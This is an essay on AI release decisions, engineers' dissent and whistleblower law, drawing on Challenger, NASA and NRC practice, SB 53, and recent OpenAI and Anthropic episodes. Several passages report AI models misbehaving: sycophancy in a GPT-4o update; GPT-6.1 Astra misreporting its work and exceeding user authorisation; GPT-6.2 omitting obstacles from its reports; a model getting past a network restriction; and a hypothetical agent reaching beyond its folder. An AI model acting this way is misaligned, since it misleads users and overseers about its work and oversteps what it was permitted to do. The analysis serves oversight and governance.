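Most of the history fits Vaughan's explanation. NASA and Thiokol had accepted damaged seals for years, and Thiokol's engineers had agreed to those flights. A manager who believed the engineers and approved the launch anyway would also have been risking the whole shuttle programme, and his own career, to save a day or two. But pressure from his colleagues and his customer better explains why Lund changed his mind within half an hour, without any new data. Probably the years of accepted damage made the engineers' evidence look weak, and the pressure then meant that they had to prove the launch was unsafe.

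A company therefore needs both remedies. If it only replaces its managers, the new ones will inherit a long list of exceptions that everyone considers normal. NASA lost Columbia seventeen years after Challenger, after a different group of managers had got used to foam falling off the fuel tank.

An internal auditor can find out which problem is worse by listing every finding that the company accepted without repair in the past year. If managers accepted 12 of 20 findings in the two weeks before each release but only 5 of 50 at other times, deadlines are probably affecting their judgement. If the two shares are similar and both are rising, the company is probably getting used to its problems.

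### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI faced a much milder version of Thiokol's choice in April 2025, when it was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), most automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before release, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

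OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on these impressions alone. It went ahead, a decision it has since called "the wrong call", and completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

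The good results were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems, so high scores on the other tests showed little about it. People tend to like being flattered, so users in the trial could have approved of the update whether it was more helpful or merely more flattering. One suspected cause of the sycophancy, a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, has much the same flaw.

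The testers had not made a clear case either, since none of them had explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. But their feedback was the only evidence collected before the release that pointed to the problem, and OpenAI in effect required it to outweigh favourable results from tests that measured other things. A manager in this position can ask whether any of the favourable tests would have come out badly if the testers were right. If none would have, the favourable results are not evidence that the testers were wrong.

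OpenAI does not mention a deadline in its account, so the case does not show that hurry caused the mistake. Habit may have played a part. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024 and expected this one to be fairly subtle.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release. It said it would act on testers' impressions or indirect measurements, even when no one can yet measure the problem directly and user trials look good. It also decided to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first.

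### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not, according to Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*, which draws on the news agency AFP.

Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems at OpenAI, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went beyond what they had authorised, carrying on without asking and sometimes trying to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Journal did not identify the two evaluations behind this judgement.

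The model was better in other ways. It could finish more demanding work without help, and it was less "lazy", OpenAI's word for giving up at obstacles. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it persistent. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

None of these reports names the person who decided. Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. Under OpenAI's published rules, the decision belonged to the chief executive or someone he had designated. Outsiders don't know whether the company's safety advisers recommended it, whether anyone disagreed, or whether the board's committee took part. The reasons match the May 2025 promise to let bad behaviour block a release, but any link is only an inference.

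OpenAI announced its decision to shelve Astra 6.1 the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, writes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models and that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. These drawbacks make it less likely that OpenAI shelved the model for publicity, a charge Jackson expected critics to make. He gives OpenAI credit but argues that such decisions should not be left to private companies, because OpenAI's competitors may not be as careful and OpenAI may not stay careful.

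Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, nearly two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The omissions resemble one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1.

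The new model may still be a clear improvement on the shelved one, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI has not published the level of honesty that GPT-6.1 failed to reach. They also can't tell whether the new model met that standard or OpenAI lowered the standard so that it would pass.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

On the night before the Challenger launch, Mulloy complained that it was a terrible time to invent a new launch rule. He had a point, because if Thiokol and NASA had agreed on a minimum launch temperature the previous summer, no manager would have had to choose one with a shuttle on the launch pad.

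Many AI companies have adopted similar rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. Nine had conditions for halting a model's release, and eight had conditions for halting its development.

Such a rule works only if the person who can waive it is willing to enforce it. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on shuttle launches because of the damaged seals. Mulloy had the authority to lift it for individual flights, and he did so six times in a row.

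OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides the work between three groups. Staff first test a model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. They decide in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached a High or Critical level of ability.

- The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the results and the planned safeguards. It can recommend a release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate.
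- The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
- The Safety and Security Committee of the board can review decisions and demand information. The board can reverse a decision.

On paper, the burden of proof is on those who want to release, since the advisers recommend a release only if they are confident that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the file agent's 6 runs would fall well below that threshold.

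The advisers have little independent power, however. OpenAI's leadership appoints them for one-year terms and chooses their chair, who has the last word within the group. They are supposed to keep their recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible". The leadership can also decide without them, because the group has no right to "filibuster". This is sensible insofar as it prevents a committee from blocking a decision simply by failing to reach one. But the rule also lets leaders release a model without the advisers. OpenAI could instead let them act alone only to stop or restrict a model.

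The advisers depend on staff who can test the models, and the status of those staff is also disputed. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

That summer, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company tightened its controls before it was certain, which is how a cautious default should work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that it paused its largest planned training run of one type. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the evidence about Astra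 and the Hugging Face breach as the reasons for slowing down.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that the model was Critical. The company released it two days later with stronger protections, which its *Safety overview* (2026) summarises.

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework describes safeguards only for the High level, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. The company announced a rewrite in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), but it does not appear to have published a new version before the release or since. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published that May to show how its practices fit new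 laws, leaves the older document as the foundation. OpenAI may have applied a strict standard internally, but readers cannot tell from the published rule whether the company met it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain large training runs. Ideally this would be a safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear companies already use safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now. A team that writes a safety case for its own model will naturally look for reasons to be confident, so the company would need someone else to look for flaws in the argument before the executive relies on it.

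### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if their abilities outran its safeguards. Version 3.0, in force from February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead promised to publish a roadmap of its safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models.

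Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also argued that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had been slow to act.

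Chris Painter of METR welcomed the plan for more public reporting, but warned that without firm thresholds, danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Vaughan described something similar at NASA. The new policy also no longer requires a pause when a competitor is close behind, which is when companies are most tempted to skip one.

Anthropic's argument is serious, because a promise to stop may protect nobody if a more reckless company then takes the market. But it depends on two claims that are hard to check: that competitors would go ahead, and that Anthropic would handle the danger better. Anthropic judges both claims itself. Under the old rule, anyone who wanted to continue had to show that the safeguards were good enough, whereas now anyone who wants Anthropic to stop has to show that the danger is serious and that the company is far enough ahead.

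OpenAI's framework has a related exception with more conditions. If another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. The Decoder noted that OpenAI introduced this framework shortly after reports that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews.

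Both companies have slowed down since then, though no rule clearly required it. When OpenAI proposed common safety standards for the industry in late 2026, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. Anthropic said it had made this decision independently of any security incidents. OpenAI's proposal would require every company to prove its safeguards before its models passed agreed limits, so that being cautious would no longer put one company at a disadvantage. The proposal did not specify who would enforce the limits.

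### What a delay costs

Managers who resist a delay are often right about how much it would hurt the business. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20 per cent more computing power. In September the company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, after one of them got past a network restriction. OpenAI acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow its releases. An engineer who asks for two more weeks seldom has to explain the delay to customers or find the money for it.

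Delaying a release can also leave customers with a worse product. If the new version fixes a security fault, customers keep the fault until the release. GPT-6.1 Astra would have finished some work that its predecessor abandoned, although the predecessor was better behaved.

Most alarms prove minor. A company that delayed a release by two weeks for each of 25 disputed findings in a year would spend 50 weeks waiting. After so many false alarms, its managers would soon stop listening, even to an engineer with a serious finding. NASA's managers had heard many worries about different parts of the shuttle and had then seen 24 flights return safely.

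That record was less reassuring than it felt. Even at the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of loss per flight, NASA had a 79 per cent chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. A long run of harmless alarms is similarly weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

A manager should also ask whether the company could undo the release. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day, although users who had acted on the model's bad advice could not undo what they had done. NASA could not undo the Challenger launch. The file agent falls between these cases, because the company can switch it off within minutes but can't make a customer's leaked passwords secret again.

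A company can usually restrict a release instead of cancelling it. According to Veja, Anthropic cancelled the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding software flaws, then released a derived version under tighter restrictions in June. On the afternoon before her release, the executive can ask whether the engineers could block the agent's access to every file outside its folder by the morning, and whether someone from another team could test the block. If both are possible, customers get the agent on time. Otherwise, she should call the customers, because the chance of a real problem is 69 per cent and the threshold is 2 per cent.

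## Recording disagreement and protecting those who disagree

Suppose the executive reads the engineer's report, accepts the team lead's explanation, and releases the agent on time without blocking its access to other folders. She has the authority to do this and may turn out to be right, but the engineer's objection is still worth keeping. If a customer's passwords later leak, the board will want to know who was warned. Even if nothing leaks, an auditor can use a file of old objections to find out how often overruled engineers were right.

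The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long recorded technical dissent through its Differing Professional Opinion programme, and NASA has done so through a formal dissent process. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own channels for dissent, and since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has set a minimum standard for such channels at large AI developers.

| Scheme | Who receives the dissent | Who must answer | By when | What reaches the top |
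|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, Differing Professional Opinion | A programme manager, who sends it to the head of the office concerned | The office head, after a panel of three has reported | Within 120 days, as a target | A summary for the commissioners |
| NASA, formal dissent | The next manager up, with notice to the one above | That manager, in writing | No fixed number of days | The dissent itself, if the employee appeals as far as NASA's head |
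| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2024 version) | The Responsible Scaling Officer, anonymously if the employee prefers | The officer, or directors if the report is about the officer | No fixed number of days | The officer's updates to the board on substantial cases |
| OpenAI, Raising Concerns Policy (2026) | A manager, or a hotline that takes anonymous reports | Managers, who must pass it on | "Promptly" | At least what SB 53 requires |
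| SB 53, large developers | The company's anonymous channel | The company | A status update every month, but no deadline for a decision | Reports and responses, to officers and directors every quarter |

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC gives its staff one process for disagreeing with decisions that are still open and another for decisions already made. An engineer who disagrees with a draft can file a non-concurrence. Her reasons and her managers' reply then go with the draft to the person who signs it, so that person cannot later claim to have been unaware of the disagreement.

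Once the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has taken a position, an employee who disagrees can file a Differing Professional Opinion. The office head appoints a panel of three people who have not worked on the question, including one from a list she provides. The panel interviews her, studies the evidence and writes a report, and the office head then decides. She can appeal the decision to the agency's most senior executive, and she can ask the NRC to publish the file.

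Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the programme in July 2013. New studies suggested that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than was assumed in its licence. Peck argued that under NRC rules the reactors should not run until the owner had shown that they could withstand the shaking. The reactors kept running while the NRC considered his case. The office head rejected his opinion in May 2014, and the senior executive rejected his appeal that September.

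Peck got a panel, written reasons, an appeal and a public file, which is much more than most dissenters get. His case shows how slow a careful answer can be, but not that the programme failed, because the NRC may have been right about the earthquakes. The NRC missed its 120-day target, but even a company that met that target would have its answer about the file agent roughly four months after the release. By then, at the rate in the tests, the agent would have left its folder about 18,000 times.

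Staff may still be afraid to use a good procedure. An internal NRC study of reprisal, completed in 2018, found that some employees believed voicing differing views had hurt their careers, and that others kept quiet because they expected the same. These are perceptions, and a poor appraisal after a dissent may have another cause, but an engineer deciding whether to file a dissent has only her perceptions to go on.

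### NASA after Columbia

The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia found that the managers responsible for the schedule could also waive technical requirements. It recommended giving that power to an independent technical authority. NASA now has three such authorities, for engineering, safety and health, with funding and reporting lines separate from those of the projects they check.

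Unlike a dissenter, who asks a manager to reconsider, the technical authority can withhold its approval. The project must then meet the requirement or escalate the dispute. In the hypothetical company, "the agent stays in its folder" would be a requirement that the head of product could not waive without a signature from someone outside her reporting line.

NASA's process starts in the meeting where the decision is made. Each person can agree, disagree but support the decision, or disagree and file a formal dissent. The second option is useful because it lets someone record a doubt without starting a formal dispute.

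When someone at NASA dissents, the two sides write a joint document containing the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and what each recommends. They send it to the next manager up and notify the manager above that one. The manager's decision goes to the dissenter in writing and into the project's records, and the dissenter may keep appealing as far as NASA's Administrator. In an emergency, both sides can present the dispute in person and write it up afterwards.

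For the 6 runs, a joint document might fit on one page. Both sides agree that two harnesses with different loggers recorded the agent outside its folder. The team lead believes both logs are wrong, and the engineer believes they are right. Both agree that the operating system's record of file openings would settle the question, and that this check would take three days. An executive who reads that page can see she is choosing between a release tomorrow and an answer on Thursday, which is hard to see when each side briefs her separately.

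In 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He accepted some risk to the shuttle, reasoning that if foam damaged it, the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections and did not appeal. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

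One safe flight doesn't show who was right, but Griffin's decision was far better informed than the decision to launch Challenger. He knew what he was overruling and gave his reasons publicly, whereas the officials who gave final permission for Challenger never learned that engineers had objected.

Scolese and O'Connor were senior, however, and a junior engineer may find it harder to disagree. In early 2004, a year after the Columbia accident, the consulting firm BST surveyed NASA's staff and found that employees were still not fully comfortable raising safety concerns with management.

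### The channels at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to protect people who reported breaches of the policy from retaliation. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising the company, to stop staff raising safety concerns publicly.

The second promise was a response to a scandal at OpenAI. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement of this kind. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not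 help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

The companies' channels are designed mainly for reporting misconduct, and the engineer with the 6 runs is not accusing anyone of it. The executive broke no rule when she preferred the team lead's explanation. An investigator who receives the engineer's complaint through a hotline may correctly conclude that everyone followed the policy and close the case without looking at the logs. The engineer would also struggle to stay anonymous, because somebody has to ask her how she read the logs, and perhaps only three people know about the runs.

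A company therefore needs both a hotline for reporting wrongdoing and something like NASA's joint document for recording honest disagreements. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how many concerns its staff raise, how long it takes to answer them or how often a decision changes as a result, so outsiders cannot tell how well either channel works.

### What California's law covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from a database of AI laws, reproduces the full text. A frontier developer, in this law, is a company that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports one of two things to the right person:

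- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk
- a breach of the law's own transparency rules, which include a large developer's duty to follow the safety framework it has published

A large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, must also provide the anonymous channel. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it. If her report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person.

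An employee who sues over retaliation must show that her report was probably a contributing factor in what the company did to her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps her a great deal, because the company holds most of the records. She can also ask the court for temporary relief, such as suspending her dismissal. The court must consider how the case might frighten her colleagues when it decides whether to grant this relief.

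But the law covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That probably includes an engineer who tests for dangerous abilities, but not one who comes across the same danger while fixing a billing tool. Contractors are not covered. An earlier version of the bill protected them, but legislators removed them to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises these late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

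The law also leaves out most risks. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. An agent that reads customers' passwords falls far short of that. If the hypothetical company built its agent on another firm's model, it may not be a frontier developer, in which case none of these protections apply.

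An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, fills part of the gap. It protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a breach of the law, and SB 53 expressly leaves it in force. The section therefore protects the billing-tool engineer if she reports that a large developer is ignoring its published framework, but not if she reports a danger that breaks no rule. Oddly, this means staff can safely report less if their company's framework is vague.

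SB 53 protects employees' reports only if they go to California's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or power to fix the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. It also does not protect reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, although companies must send incident reports to that office and the public may also submit them.

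The law requires the company to send monthly updates to the person who made the report, but it sets no deadline for finishing the investigation and does not require a pause in the meantime. The $1 million penalties cover publishing, incident reports, false statements and breaches of the framework. They do not cover failure to run the anonymous channel, though employees may have other remedies. The attorney general's first annual summary of employee reports is due on January 1, 2027, so there is no official count yet of how many people have used the law.

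### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a much wider group: employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff, shareholders, and colleagues who help someone report. From August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of that act.

Under the directive, an organisation with at least 50 workers generally needs an internal channel for reports. It must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of acknowledging it, tell the person who made it what has been done. She can also report directly to a public authority. She may go to the press if neither route leads to proper action in time, or immediately if there is an imminent danger to the public. If her employer treats her worse afterwards, it has to prove that it did so for reasons other than her report.

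The European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for such reports in November 2025. People can write anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can ask them questions and send them updates through an encrypted mailbox. The tool is mainly useful for reporting breaches of duties that the AI Office itself enforces, especially those of companies that make general-purpose models.

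The directive protects reports of breaches of law. It does not cover an engineer in Paris who thinks a lawful release is reckless, and she would have the same problem in San Francisco. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further. It treats it as a sign of a healthy company that staff who tell authorities about systemic risks face no retaliation. But the code is voluntary, and a worker cannot rely on it in court as she can on the directive.

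### The federal bill

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions.

The federal bill would fill several gaps in California's law. It covers contractors and former employees. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that whistleblowers would need only to act in good faith, without proving that anyone had broken a law. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), an "AI violation" would include a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, which might cover an engineer whose warning was overruled. The bill protects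 reports to regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress, but it does not list journalists or outside evaluators either.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A separate draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would also protect whistleblowers, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was reworking a bill she had written with Obernolte and might go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which may change the prospects, but nobody can rely on either proposal yet.

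### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as October 1, 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, the researchers had argued inside OpenAI against new designs that would make models' written reasoning harder to read. Balesni wrote a proposal for companies to rule out such designs and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that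 OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

On September 1 The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. About a week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

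OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were fired. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the stated reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three call the stated reasons pretexts and deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

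OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. Its research leaders said in an October 9 statement that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns (reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The company told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). It told the Journal that using Signal, which was not an approved channel, was only one reason for the firings, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem.

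Both sides accept that the three lost their jobs after a leak investigation and that some of them used Signal. OpenAI has not published what information it believes they mishandled, though it may have good legal reasons for not doing so. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the dispute.

Some of the evidence points away from simple retaliation. The three had criticised OpenAI openly for some time. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so. But a company that tolerates criticism on social media may still react badly when the critics talk to auditors. The differing explanations don't settle whether the firings were retaliation either, since each of the three could have broken a different rule.

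A lawsuit under SB 53 could make more information public, but the researchers would first have to show that the law's definitions cover them and what they disclosed. They probably count as covered employees. The law might protect Balesni's conversations with a board member and an executive if a court accepted that a warning about future model designs describes a specific danger. It would not protect what he or Korbak told Greenblatt, because it does not cover disclosures to outside evaluators. If the researchers did qualify for protection, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

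An earlier case was just as hard to judge from outside. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

The effect on colleagues doesn't depend on who is right. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. This is one side's account, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff, but it is plausible because people who can't tell which act got someone fired will tend to avoid anything that resembles it.

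### Secrets and warnings

OpenAI has real secrets to protect. Competitors would pay a great deal for the design of its models, and a public description of a gap in its monitoring would help attackers. If a company let each employee decide alone what to disclose, both kinds of secret would soon leak.

But the most important warnings may concern what the company most wants to hide. The three researchers were worried about model designs. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, it told its own employees to share information freely except in a few categories, including model architectures. A clear rule is much better than leaving people to guess, but this one means that an engineer who thinks a new architecture is dangerous cannot discuss the details with METR.

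A company could get round this by restricting who may hear a secret instead of what a dissenter may say. It could let an engineer tell anything, including the architecture, to the board's safety committee, the head of internal audit and the public authorities named in law. With anyone else, she could share what is on a published list, and the company would name a person who must rule on doubtful cases within, say, two working days. In their letter of October 8, the researchers asked for something close to this when they urged OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess.

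Disappearing messages make the conflict worse for both employer and employee. Korbak calls them a basic security practice, and they do protect people if a phone is stolen. But an employer that finds deleted chats during a leak investigation will suspect that they contained the leak, and an innocent employee can no longer show what she wrote. An engineer who wants her disagreement to stay on record should put it in a system that the company keeps, and give internal audit a copy that her own managers can't delete.

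### Anonymous dissent at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some disagreement reaches the public anonymously. In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. She cites more than two dozen unnamed sources. Some think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are, and staff who knew the models well feared that executives would put profit first.

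OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may hold back "even when it costs us".

Although two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, it is a small number compared with the thousands of people the two companies employ. The article describes the sources as "familiar with the internal debates", so some may not be employees, and people who talk to reporters are probably unhappier than their colleagues. The article therefore shows that serious disagreement exists but not how common it is. Readers also can't tell whether the sources had tried the internal channels first.

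Employees have dissented under their own names as well. More than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed the July letter calling for slower development, and Wang guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of the workforce. Signing a letter about the whole industry with a thousand others is much safer than objecting alone to your own manager's release, so the letter is weak evidence of whether an engineer would object alone.

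Before each major release, a board committee could have internal audit ask everyone who tested the model whether they would release it, and report the numbers with the reasons. The committee would then hear staff's views directly rather than through the press. If 4 of 30 testers would not release the model, the directors can ask to hear from those four.

### When a channel absorbs dissent

A formal channel can also make it easier to ignore people who disagree. A company can thank an engineer for her objection, log it and send her monthly updates, yet still release the system as planned. Any further protest then looks unreasonable because she has already used the proper route, and executives can tell the board that the company has a process for dissent.

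A dissent channel that never changes a decision is a warning sign. Suppose staff file 20 dissents in two years, and every decision stands. If each dissent had even a one in five chance of deserving a change, a fair process would reject all 20 only about 1.2 per cent of the time (0.8²⁰). Either the dissents were unusually weak or nobody was really reconsidering the decisions. A channel in which every dissent succeeds would also be suspicious, because it would suggest that people file only when they are sure to win.

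The other sign is whether the answer comes before the release, since a later one can only improve future decisions. The NRC's non-concurrence process puts the dissent in front of the signer before she signs. An AI company could easily do the same by making the release form invalid unless every open dissent is attached with a written reply. For the most serious findings, a dissent could also pause the release for two or three days, long enough for someone outside the team to review the finding. The company could allow only one pause per finding to stop people from using pauses to block whatever they dislike.

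When the executive overrules the engineer, she should also write down what would change her mind. For the file agent, that might be a single confirmed case of the agent opening a customer's file outside its folder. Internal audit then checks the customers' logs after two weeks. If it finds such a case, the engineer's objection is reopened automatically, so the engineer doesn't have to find the courage to raise it again.

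## Checking the audit from outside

Suppose the hypothetical company now has an audit team, an escalation table and a dissent channel, and its board committee reads that there were three safety findings last quarter. The directors would like to take this as good news. But the number they see depends on how many problems exist (*N*), what share of them staff notice (*d*), and what share of those reach the committee (*s*):

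findings reported = *N* × *d* × *s*

A company with 5 problems will report 3 if its staff notice 80 per cent of them and pass on 75 per cent of what they notice. A company with 60 problems will also report 3 if its staff notice 25 per cent and pass on 20 per cent of those. A fall from 6 findings to 3 is just as ambiguous. To tell the difference, the directors need evidence that does not come through the managers they are checking. A regulator needs it even more, because the company decides what to tell the regulator.

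### What Cruise told its regulators

On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees met state and federal regulators the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for the company, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees, including senior leaders and lawyers, had known about the dragging before those meetings. The employees who met the regulators planned to play the full video instead of describing the dragging themselves. In several meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise described what the regulators might have missed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said it had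 learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's permits on October 24.

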